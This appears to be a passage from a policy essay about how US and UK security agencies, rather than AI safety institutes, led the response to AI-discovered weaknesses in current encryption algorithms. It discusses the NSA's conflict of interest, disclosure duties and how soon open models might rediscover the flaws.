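Britain's NCSC heard about the discovery from the Americans. It confirmed that the finding was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It is unclear what part the AI bodies played. US CAISI and the UK institute both test unreleased models for hacking ability, so they may have helped in private.

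#### Why the security agencies led

The security agencies were better placed to reduce the danger. The NSA sets encryption requirements for the US government's most sensitive networks and employs mathematicians who can check whether a claimed weakness is real. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, had already published replacement encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to the companies, these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. An AI authority's main power, to make a developer change its model, would have helped little because others could still find the flaws.

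The older agencies therefore provided the coverage and capacity to protect networks. But the developers probably had no legal duty to tell anyone. The EU defines a serious incident by harm such as death, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a mathematical discovery that nobody has misused causes none of these. Two American companies chose to tell their own government, but a company from another country might have chosen differently.

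Even the NSA relied on the companies' consent. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). Three days after the NSA's warning, the companies issued a statement that did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

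The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American networks. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years to use it for spying, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tools. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The NSA acted more openly in December 2026, when it told its own networks to switch, but the public does not know how long it had known by then. An independent AI body would have less reason to delay a warning.

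AI bodies could also estimate how soon other models will find the same weaknesses. The UK institute's tests suggest that downloadable models match closed ones on hacking tasks four to seven months after the closed models' release. If the same gap applied to cryptography, and the companies released comparable models soon, anyone might be able to rediscover the weaknesses by the summer of 2027, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption. The gap for cryptography could be longer or shorter, because the institute tested hacking, not mathematics. Hospitals and banks that have not yet started to replace their encryption need an estimate of that date more than the name of the algorithm.
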